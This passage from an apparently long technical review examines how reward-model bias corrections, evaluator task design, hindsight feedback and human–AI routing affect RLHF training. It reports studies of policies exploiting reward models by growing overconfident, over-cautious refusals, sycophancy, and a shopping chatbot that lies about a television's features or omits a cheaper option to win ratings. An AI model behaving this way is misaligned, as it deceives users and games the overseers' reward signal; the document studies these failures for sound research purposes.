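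Bu and colleagues' method keeps a separate score for length and learns from the prompt how much weight to give it. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy to the uncorrected one by 37% to 28%, and the resulting policy's answers averaged 228 tokens instead of 261. These results come from a single training run, with no reported uncertainty.

To find out why a correction lowers the true reward, Lamparth and colleagues suggest training separate policies with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction applied. If a partial correction helps, the full one was too strong. If none helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and rescaling won't fix the problem.

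### A shorter but less accurate model

Removing one bias can also shift training toward another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. The training algorithm was GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

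$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here n_tok is the number of tokens in the answer. At λ = 8, 50 extra tokens lower the score by four points. The experiment included four training runs at each strength (0, 4 and 8), with different random seeds and 600 steps per run.

Afterwards they tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and on TriviaQA, where models have to produce the answers themselves. On TriviaQA the models also gave the probability that each answer was right.

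| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at about the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. At λ = 8, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy and both confidence measures were statistically significant. The size of the accuracy loss at that strength is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the answers were significantly shorter, but the other changes were at or near the threshold of significance. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model dropped a correct answer when challenged, did not change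 significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that expressing doubt takes words and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a policy under pressure to be brief can drop its hedges first and lose little reward. They didn't test whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence to earn reward.

The numbers only partly support this explanation. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 at λ = 8. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The penalty may have damaged the model's recall of facts, with the shift toward confidence playing a small part. The experiment also used only one reward model, one small policy and one set of prompts.

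Other evidence suggests that the side effect isn't always confidence. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, applied the same kind of penalty to three other models and found that quality still declined late in training. The remaining problem appeared to be over-cautious refusals, although Miao and colleagues showed this with examples and did not measure it against the unpenalized policy.

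### Why a fixed test can't detect it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers to confirm that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answer. Training then moves the policy toward whatever scores highest among the answers it can write, and many of those are unlike any in the test set.

Suppose a model can write three kinds of answer. The reward model gives careful answers a score of 1 and brief answers that state a falsehood with complete certainty a score of 2, both before and after a correction. The correction lowers the score of padded answers from 3 to 0. The test contains only careful and padded answers, so the corrected reward model passes by scoring the careful ones higher.

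One starting model gives careful answers 60% of the time and padded answers 40% of the time, and none of its answers are falsely certain. Training it on the corrected reward with a KL weight of 0.5 makes 92% of its answers careful. Another starting model gives 50% careful, 40% padded and 10% falsely certain answers. The same training makes 57% of its answers falsely certain, compared with 3% under the uncorrected reward. The test score is the same in both cases, even though the correction replaced padding with false certainty in the second model.

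Adding some falsely certain answers to the test would show that they score highly, but not how often a particular model will write them after training. That depends on the starting model and the optimization pressure. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models with identical measurements on the fixed test, including the true reward of each test answer. The same correction leads to a different outcome for each model after training, so no score calculated from the test answers alone can distinguish these outcomes.

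They also found a milder form of the problem in Huang and colleagues' calibration. Across five reward models, the calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. But best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, and there the correlation grew slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and for most of the models it now favoured shorter answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, two of the five picked worse ones than before the correction, as judged by an AI evaluator with an adjustment for length, though the differences were under two percentage points. On school mathematics, however, one reward model's picks fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%.

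A method from Fein and colleagues did better in the same comparison. It finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt, then removes that direction. Four of the five reward models improved according to the AI evaluator, but the fifth won only 46.2% of comparisons with its uncorrected version. The two papers share several authors, who left the calibration at its default strength, so an independent comparison would be useful.

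### What would show that a correction worked

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original.

| Outcome | True reward | Other biases |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | Unchanged |
| Success with a side effect | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Stays the same or falls | At least one changes |
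| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged |
| No visible effect | Stays the same | Unchanged |

A correction can also belong in different rows depending on the data used to fit it, such as human judgments or those of AI evaluators. Under the definitions, any change in another bias counts, even a reduction, so a length correction that also made a model less sycophantic would not qualify as a plain success. For a developer, whether the other bias increased or decreased matters more than which row the correction belongs in.

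To show that a correction worked, a developer would have to run best-of-N or a short training run with both the original and the corrected reward model. The developer should report the true reward and, at a minimum, changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues also want results for at least two starting models from different families, and the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction. The spread matters because halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL weight. The policy then changes less, even though the reward model ranks all answers the same way.

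None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough to establish success by this standard. Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve report an improvement after training or selection but don't track the other biases, and the remaining 13 don't isolate or measure the effect on the true reward. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, although a length penalty could plausibly affect it. Some corrections may still have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues' method, one of the twelve, improved length-adjusted results in all seven settings tested and may have had no side effects.

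Correcting several biases together leaves fewer for training to exploit, but a reward model with no measurable link to length, bold text or exclamation marks on the test answers can still show one on the answers that training produces. Lamparth and colleagues describe a method that brought several such correlations close to zero on test data, but no one checked what happened after training.

CIRM comes closer to the standard than most. Shinoda and colleagues trained policies from two model families on the corrected labels, compared them with policies trained on uncorrected ones, and reported quality and length. Their main results omit the policies' confidence, their sycophancy, and how often they used the other four features CIRM targets. BiasReducer, another 2026 method for several biases, needs the same measurements to support a claim of success. Even a complete report would cover only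 the biases its authors thought to measure. For example, a check of length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed the over-cautious refusals that Miao and colleagues noticed.

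## Changing what evaluators are asked to do

A plain comparison doesn't record why the evaluator preferred an answer, so developers who correct the data later have to guess how much of the preference was bias. They can avoid some of this guesswork by changing the task. Besides screening out inconsistent evaluators, they can ask evaluators to judge single passages or separate qualities, have someone other than the user judge the answer, or wait to ask for a judgment until the advice has had consequences.

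### Marking the passages that need fixing

CH-Wang and colleagues, who timed comparisons of long answers about a document, also had evaluators highlight passages they liked or disliked. For each disliked passage, evaluators ticked reasons such as a factual error, a misleading use of the source or too many words. They highlighted an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

The Llama model that wrote each answer then revised it, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each revision and the version before it became a preference pair, with the revision as the chosen answer. Two answers with an average of 4.7 disliked passages each yield 9.4 pairs, and the evaluator's choice between the two answers adds one more, for a total of 10.4. The full protocol took 455 seconds instead of 419, so the time per pair fell to about 44 seconds.

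The saving is smaller than it looks, because 9.4 of the 10.4 pairs are synthetic. No evaluator compared the two versions. The researchers assumed each revision was better, but acknowledge that a half-revised answer may be inconsistent and so worse than the original.

They trained copies of the Llama model on different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the copies' answers to 40 new prompts. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, a scale on which a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of comparisons.

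| Training | Preference pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Imitating the fully revised answers | 0 | 1377 |
| Evaluators' choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first revision | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and its full revision | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive revisions, sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive revisions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

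By these ratings, the model trained on all successive revisions should beat the one trained on evaluators' choices about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the rating gap is 4 to 247 points, so people probably preferred the model trained on revisions, but by an uncertain margin. Using all 1,303 pairs instead of 277 added only 14 points, which suggests that the kind of pair mattered much more than the number of pairs.

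The comparison is slightly uneven. Before training on pairs, the models in the last four rows were trained to imitate the fully revised answers, while the model trained on evaluators' choices was not. Imitation alone didn't improve the rating, but it may have made the later training more effective.

Marking passages could reduce length bias, because the model was instructed to keep each revised passage about as long as the original. It would then learn little about length from the pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't measure this, or any change in confidence bias or sycophancy. The method also depends on evaluators noticing errors. If nobody marks a false but confident sentence, it will probably stay in both versions. Training on that pair then doesn't correct the error, but it doesn't reinforce the error either, as training on a plain comparison might.

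### Scoring qualities separately

An evaluator can also give an answer separate scores for accuracy, completeness and style, which the developer combines into a weighted average. Suppose a polished but partly wrong answer gets 2, 4 and 5 out of 5, while a plainer, correct one gets 5, 3 and 3. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the polished answer wins 4.1 to 3.4. If the developer swaps the weights for accuracy and style, the correct answer wins 4.0 to 3.2. Separate scores let the developer see that style was deciding the outcome and reduce its weight without collecting new judgments.

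Asking evaluators separate questions can also reveal a preference for agreement. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who picked it were especially likely to feel it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to think their chosen chatbot had given the most useful advice. If developers had recorded only the overall choice, they might have wrongly concluded that people preferred the sycophantic chatbot for its advice.

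People can also recognize sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. The difference was 2.17 for uncritical agreement but only 0.46 for excitement, so participants didn't give every quality the same score. However, these chatbots differed sharply, and subtler flattery would be harder to detect.

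In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the weights also changes a trained model. They started from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. An AI model turned it into 329 separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and the experiments used 89 of them.

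The researchers ran the procedure on three open models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. Each model scored candidate answers on the 89 behaviours, then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the whole constitution. The reward was a weighted sum of the scores, using the weights that most closely reproduced the model's rankings. For Gemma, sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. This preference would have been hard to find in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see it in the weights and reverse it.

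Sycophancy is hard to score from a single answer because praise may be deserved. The grader therefore compared each answer with a new answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the assessment had changed. The penalty also applied to answers that leaned away from the user's opinion to appear independent.

For each training prompt, the researchers selected the answer with the highest reward from a prepared set, then trained the model to imitate it. To test the model, they asked it to rate a text from 1 to 5, once after the user claimed to like the text and once after the user claimed to dislike it. As the sycophancy penalty increased, the average difference between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It shrank even for arguments, although the sycophancy training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained,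 partly because the grader's scores were imprecise.

A second experiment tested whether separate scores also keep biased choices from affecting the model. The researchers changed labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. The rubric had a score for whether an answer treated people differently by gender, but not for which gender it favoured, so the reward could learn little of the stereotype. Models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations as the share of altered labels rose, while those trained with the rubric changed little. Part of this difference may come from the data, because the researchers also fitted the rubric's weights to unaltered rankings from other tasks, but fine-tuned the ordinary reward models only on the job recommendations.

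The reduction in sycophancy lasted through training, but AI models supplied all the preferences and scores, so the study doesn't show whether human scores would work as well. Selecting from a fixed set of answers also put less pressure on the reward than reinforcement learning would, since the policy couldn't search for new answers that exploit it. Gaebler and colleagues warn that optimization may shift toward behaviours missing from the rubric, which is also a risk when correcting a finished reward model.

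When people score qualities separately, their overall impression of an answer can influence each score. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers, even though those answers contained more. In the example above, suppose the polished answer's style raises its accuracy score from 2 to 4. With the new weights it gets 4.2 and again beats the correct answer's 4.0. Lowering the weight on style further won't remove this influence, because style now affects the result through the accuracy score. Asking different people about each quality may not help, because the study already used different crowdworkers to mark errors and to rate overall quality. It would also multiply the reading time.

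Evaluators' explanations are another way to learn which qualities mattered. He, Qi and colleagues gave a language model examples of one evaluator's past judgments and asked it to predict that person's next ones. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a model without such examples, and the evaluator's spoken reasons helped most. Records of what evaluators clicked and how long they looked cost less to collect but often made the predictions worse. The researchers didn't test whether explanations reduce bias. Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people readily defend choices they never made, so an explanation may not give the real reason for a choice.

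### Having someone else judge the answer

Developers could also stop people from judging answers to their own prompts. John Schulman, lead author of the paper that introduced PPO, suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, especially if that person is a user (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). He calls the question "important and understudied".

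The evidence for this is indirect. Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement with invalid moral and personal claims much more than the evaluators behind two other datasets did. But according to Lambert's description of Anthropic's interface, the crowdworkers behind one of those datasets, HH-RLHF, also judged their own conversations. Writing the prompt therefore can't explain the whole difference, and a personal stake in the answer may matter more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the direction and size of the pressure to agree depend partly on how the feedback was collected. The pressure also depends on the subject, the validity of the claim and the user's openness to other views, so comparing existing datasets can't isolate the effect of who judges.

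Outsiders also care how a reply treats the asker. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), people judged replies to someone else's account of a personal dispute. They preferred receptive replies, which engage with the asker's view without simply deferring to it, and this preference wasn't limited to participants who sympathized with the asker. Outside evaluators will therefore probably still prefer a considerate tone, which is fine as long as the reply tells the asker when he is wrong.

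Separating the roles also makes long conversations harder to collect. When evaluators judge every reply, the conversation normally continues from the reply they chose. If the person writing the prompts can't choose, someone else has to be available at every turn, which Lambert considers impractical. A developer could instead have one person hold the conversation and another judge only the final reply later. The second person would have to read the whole exchange and might still not know what the first meant by a question.

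A first test could show the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, without training a model. If the writers chose the more agreeable answer 60% of the time and strangers 55%, about 1,530 pairs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 57 seconds per pair, each group would need about 24 hours of judging. Training afterwards would test whether the difference in choices also produces a less sycophantic model.

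### Waiting for the outcome

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot before her purchase arrives is rating how well she expects it to turn out, which the chatbot can influence. Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot admits this, she leaves without buying, which counts as 0 on Liang and colleagues' scale. If it falsely claims that one model has 8K, she may be 95% sure of making a purchase worth 1, with a 5% risk of one worth −1. She then expects a value of 0.9 but gets −1. The lie therefore earns a higher rating than the honest answer if she gives feedback at the end of the conversation, but a lower one if she waits until the television is delivered.

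Hindsight feedback could therefore reduce confidence bias when the outcome shows whether a claim was true. But if customers need a month to discover a fault, their ratings may apply to an old version of the model. Liang and colleagues avoided this wait with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a language model simulates the purchase and its result before the evaluator gives a rating. In the simulation, a false claim could change what the customer bought but not the product's features.

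In their simulations with Llama 2, PPO training on immediate feedback produced average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the purchases had an average value of −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but the value rose to 0.18. The simulator didn't have to be very good, since the value was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, in place of a model with 70 billion parameters. However, these outcomes were unusually simple, because a product either met the customer's requirement or didn't.

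Some advice has consequences that unfold over years. If the simulation stops after N steps, the error in the estimated difference between two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r is the benefit at each step and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. With γ at 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 without hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40. It covers only the consequences left out, so it assumes that the simulated ones are accurate.

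In the human study, customers lowered their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback once they knew the outcome, so hindsight changes what real evaluators report. Of the customers who used that chatbot, 64% regretted their purchase, compared with 23% for the one trained with hindsight. Training with hindsight therefore helped real users, at least in ten shopping scenarios with pre-written replies.

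The ratings used in training, however, came from an AI evaluator rather than from people. To check the evaluator, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with it every time. Ten matches out of ten are still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. The evidence on sycophancy is also weak. On a general test where lower is better, the model trained with hindsight scored 0.667, the starting model 0.685, and the model trained on immediate feedback 0.700.

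Feedback given in hindsight can also miss what the chatbot leaves out. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although it had information about another for $770. After the purchase, the customer would find that her dishwasher had adjustable racks and would have no reason to complain. Telling her about every product afterwards would expose the omission, but real customers seldom find out about the products they didn't buy.

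## Dividing the work between human and AI evaluators

An AI evaluator, like the one that rated Liang and colleagues' simulated purchases, can replace people completely. It can also judge most cases and leave the rest to people, which is called routing. Or it can assist a person, who makes the decision, by finding evidence or pointing out flaws.

### What replacement saves

In the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the crowdworkers for about a tenth of a cent per comment, roughly an eightieth of the human price. It cost $28 to have GPT-5.2 label all 25,974 comments that another model had picked out as relevant to immigration, while the 3,800 human labels in the training set cost $316.

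The researchers trained four small language models to detect hostile comments, once on each set of labels, and tested them against the majority verdicts of human evaluators. Three of the four did better with the larger, AI-labelled set. The best scored 0.77 with that set and 0.73 with the smaller one, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives hostile and other comments equal weight. When trained on 3,800 labels from each source, three of the four did about equally well whichever source was used, so the low price of AI labels helped largely by making more of them affordable.

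The quality of the AI's labels depended on how the researchers asked. When a single question covered the whole definition of hostility, GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of the comments about welfare and economic competition. With two separate questions, it flagged 34%, almost the same share as people did. Both GPT-5.2 and an open Qwen model still flagged comments about border control far more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points depending on the model and settings. This topic had almost no effect on the overall scores, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

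An AI evaluator can be better than a few people at estimating what a group thinks. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked language models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. The right answer was the average opinion of at least 50 people from that group. One AI estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own opinions.

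This is less strange than it sounds, because one person's yes or no reveals little about a group's average. For k evaluators, the expected squared error of their average is

$$\mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

where μ is the evaluators' average error, V is how much their answers vary, and γ is the correlation between their errors. More evaluators shrink only the last term. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, randomly chosen women who report their own views have μ and γ of zero and V of 0.24. The average of four answers then has an expected squared error of 0.06, the same as an AI estimate that is typically off by 24 percentage points. An AI doesn't have to be very good to match that.

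Asking the same model repeatedly improved its estimate only modestly, because its answers hardly varied and its average error remained. Amin and colleagues expect people to keep an advantage over AI for small or rarely studied groups. The researchers could measure the AI's accuracy only because they had the opinions of at least 50 people to compare it with.

### Biases of AI evaluators

AI evaluators share several biases with people and have others of their own. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluators, lists preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position, majority opinions and recognizable names. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because a developer can show each pair in both orders and discard verdicts that change.

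Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with native speakers as evaluators in ten Indian languages and found that GPT-4 declared fewer ties and gave higher scores. It put its own answers at the top of most rankings, while people ranked them in the upper middle. GPT-4 and the human evaluators agreed fairly well when choosing between two answers, but less well when scoring single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia.

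The preference for length is partly a preference for detail. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers with answers it had written under special instructions. Answers that were repeated three times or filled with loosely related material lost more often than they won, while answers written to be comprehensive won more often. A prompt that asked for rich detail, relevance and logic raised the win rate from 50% to 70%. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, but any developer could obtain it without improving the model. To reduce the bias, Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

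Tone affects AI evaluators too. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers changed how confident scientific papers sounded, but not their content, then had language models review them. Confidence had a strong and consistent effect on the reviews. Making the English more or less like a native speaker's had a smaller effect, which varied between models. The AI reviewers also raised different arguments about the rewritten papers, so a developer who read their reasons might not suspect that tone had influenced the verdict. *JudgeProfile* (2026) also links AI evaluators' choices to assertiveness and elaboration, and somewhat less strongly to verbosity.

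### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Routing aims to use people where the AI is weakest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained people judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the right answer.

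The AI evaluator was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the AI's answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

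The human evaluators were 475 crowdworkers who could search the web but had no AI assistance. Their single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and their majority votes 80.6%, though an appendix gives the latter as 84.7%. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, so replacing the crowdworkers with it would have raised accuracy. Accuracy was higher still, at 89.3%, when people judged the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower and the AI judged the rest.

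The calculation is short. The AI was right on about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences. On the 280 doubtful ones it was right only 60.5% of the time, or about 169 times, so it must have been right on about 1,513 of the other 1,638. People's majority votes were right on 71.3% of the doubtful sentences, or about 200. Together that makes 1,713 correct verdicts, which is 89.3% of 1,918. More generally, the gain over the AI alone is

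$$\text{share sent to people} \times (\text{people's accuracy there} - \text{AI's accuracy there})$$

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points. People were less accurate on the doubtful sentences than on the others, but the AI's accuracy fell much further, from 92% to 60.5%.

The gain is small, but routing also saves most of the human work, because people judged only 15% of the sentences. Sending people many more would have made the results worse, since the combination beat the AI alone only at confidence thresholds below 0.74. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the highest accuracy on the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be a little smaller.

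*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes sending cases the reward model is uncertain about to a stronger AI evaluator, which is slower and more expensive. This can help when the text is unfamiliar to the reward model, but it doesn't add human judgment.

For preference pairs, low confidence may also mean that neither answer is clearly better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found many such pairs in its data. It had annotators start with objective, uncontroversial pairs, and discarded any pair for which an annotator couldn't determine a preference. DeepMind's rule, which would have sent people the hard cases first, made sense for facts because every sentence had a right answer. On preference pairs, it could take up most of the evaluators' time with nearly arbitrary choices.

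### Showing evaluators the AI's work

The AI's output can also help the person who judges the doubtful sentences, even though the AI did worse than people on these sentences. Jain and colleagues divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without assistance, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual ratings in the groups with the most informative results were right on the 280 sentences.

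| What evaluators saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing versions of the full output | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

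(The figure of 45% follows from the other two in its row, given that the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences.)

Evaluators who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI, accepting wrong verdicts on sentences they would often have judged correctly alone. Adding the AI's confidence score didn't prevent this. Showing the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing only the verdict lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong too, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

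The AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points on one group of sentences and lowered it by about 16 on the other. They help overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. Showing them on easier sentences, where the AI is usually right, could therefore raise average accuracy, but the AI alone is more accurate than people on those sentences, so there is little reason to ask people.

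Quotations helped without causing this harm, and they were the only form of assistance that significantly improved accuracy over the whole set. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. If the AI quotes a page with the correct date of a battle but misreads it, an evaluator who sees only the quotation can still reach the right verdict. A program had checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so evaluators could trust that the quotations were real, though not that the sources were correct.

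Simple safeguards did little to reduce overreliance on the AI. The instructions and a label on the output both warned evaluators that the AI could be wrong. In a further test, evaluators could double their pay by reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still relied on them too much. Among evaluators without assistance, the bonus raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that people rely less on an AI if they must record their own decision before seeing its advice, but the DeepMind experiments didn't try that.

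People can also trust an AI because its work looks better. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared a person's annotations with an AI's. They agreed with the two about equally often on individual sentences, but when they had to choose an annotator overall, 44% preferred the AI and 23% the person. The researchers attribute this to the AI's style and structure. People show a similar preference for polished answers in ordinary comparisons.

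### How the combined system reached 91.3%

To combine assistance with routing, Jain and colleagues needed several assisted ratings of each sentence, so they ran another experiment in which 264 people saw the search results and quotations. Single ratings of the 280 doubtful sentences were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 84.5%. The majority votes therefore give about 237 correct verdicts instead of 200. Adding the AI's 1,513 correct verdicts brings overall accuracy to 91.2%, which matches the reported 91.3% apart from rounding.

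The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% should not all be credited to the quotations. The unassisted ratings behind the 89.3% came from the start of the project. The assisted ratings came later, from an experiment open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the evaluators had already practised the task. The experiment with ten separate groups is a fairer test of the quotations, because its unassisted group worked at the same time as the others. In that experiment, quotations added six points to the accuracy of single ratings, which would add about 0.9 points to the accuracy of the combined system.

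In a third round of experiments, evaluators from the same pool had become more accurate with practice. Without assistance, they were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer helped significantly. With routing and majority votes, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations.

Seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, now clearly lowered evaluators' accuracy on the doubtful sentences, to 70.0%, about four points below that of evaluators who saw no AI output. In the earlier round, the full output had not significantly affected overall accuracy. Evaluators who can find good sources themselves gain less from the AI's search but can still be misled by its verdict.

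The researchers compared the pool of evaluators at different times and did not follow the same individuals, so some of the improvement could come from weaker evaluators leaving. Either way, a developer can't test an assistant once and assume it will still help the same workforce a few months later.

### Critiques and debates

An AI assistant can also criticize an answer instead of checking its facts. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code to help people find bugs. Jain and colleagues describe the results as promising but mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but a person working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also included more false ones, and a person who can't tell the two apart has little to add.

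In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that each side will expose the other's mistakes. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debate with more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. According to Jain and colleagues, the gains appear when the models have information that the judge lacks, such as a story only they can read. When the judge has the same information, debate has given little benefit, and more rounds of argument haven't helped.

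In 2025, the DeepMind experiment included a simple debate whose human judges could look things up themselves. Each evaluator saw two complete fact-checks of a sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and one that it wasn't. This avoided the over-reliance that a single fact-check caused, but overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Evaluators may have ignored the arguments because they had to read twice as much text as with the next-longest form of assistance.

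This was a weak version of debate, because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides and neither side could answer the other. It still shows that low over-reliance is not enough, because evaluators who ignore an assistant avoid over-reliance without improving.

Critiques and debates might work better if they gave the evaluator evidence she could check, as the useful part of the fact-checks did. A critique could quote the line of code that fails and include an input that makes it fail, but leave the verdict to the evaluator. She could then run the code instead of deciding whether the critic sounds convincing. The experiments described here did not test that format.

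### What routing and assistance depend on

Routing requires an AI that is less confident when it is less accurate. DeepMind's AI met this condition fairly well, but not completely. Of its roughly 236 mistakes, only 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences, so the other 125 never reached a person. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence correctly, the combined accuracy would have been 93.5%.

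Training on AI labels can make this problem worse. When Hakimi and colleagues trained small models on human labels, 2–14% of the models' errors had a confidence above 0.90. The range was 11–30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21–39% with labels from Qwen. If the same happens in reward models, a developer who switches to AI evaluators to save money will find it harder to identify the cases that still need a person.

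People and the AI must also make different mistakes. In the DeepMind study, their mistakes overlapped somewhat. Unassisted evaluators did worse on the doubtful sentences that the AI got wrong, but still judged most of them correctly.

The overlap could be larger for evaluator biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and AI evaluators. Suppose an answer cites an invented study in a bulleted list, and the AI approves it with high confidence. Routing then wouldn't send the answer to a person, and a person who did check it might approve it for the same reasons. Their agreement would be mistaken for confirmation that the answer is good.

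Finally, AI assistance needs to give evaluators evidence they can check. A quotation can settle when a battle took place, but not whether a reply to a grieving user is kind. Some questions have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same mental health responses with the same rubric. Their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement, and interviews suggested that they worked from incompatible clinical frameworks. A rule that routes difficult cases by accuracy can't be used to choose among them.

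### If the AI is better on every case

Routing cases between people and an AI improves accuracy only if developers can identify cases on which people do better. If the AI is more accurate than people at every level of its confidence, sending people the cases at any of those levels lowers overall accuracy. This holds even if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, because the cases that are hard for the AI are even harder for people. People might still be right on some cases the AI gets wrong, but developers would need another signal to find them. If the AI is at least as good as people on every case, there are no such cases.

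Checkable evidence would probably stay useful the longest, since checking a quotation is easier than finding one. But it may only bring people closer to the AI's level. When people judged all 1,918 sentences in the third DeepMind round, those with assistance did better than those without it but didn't surpass the AI.

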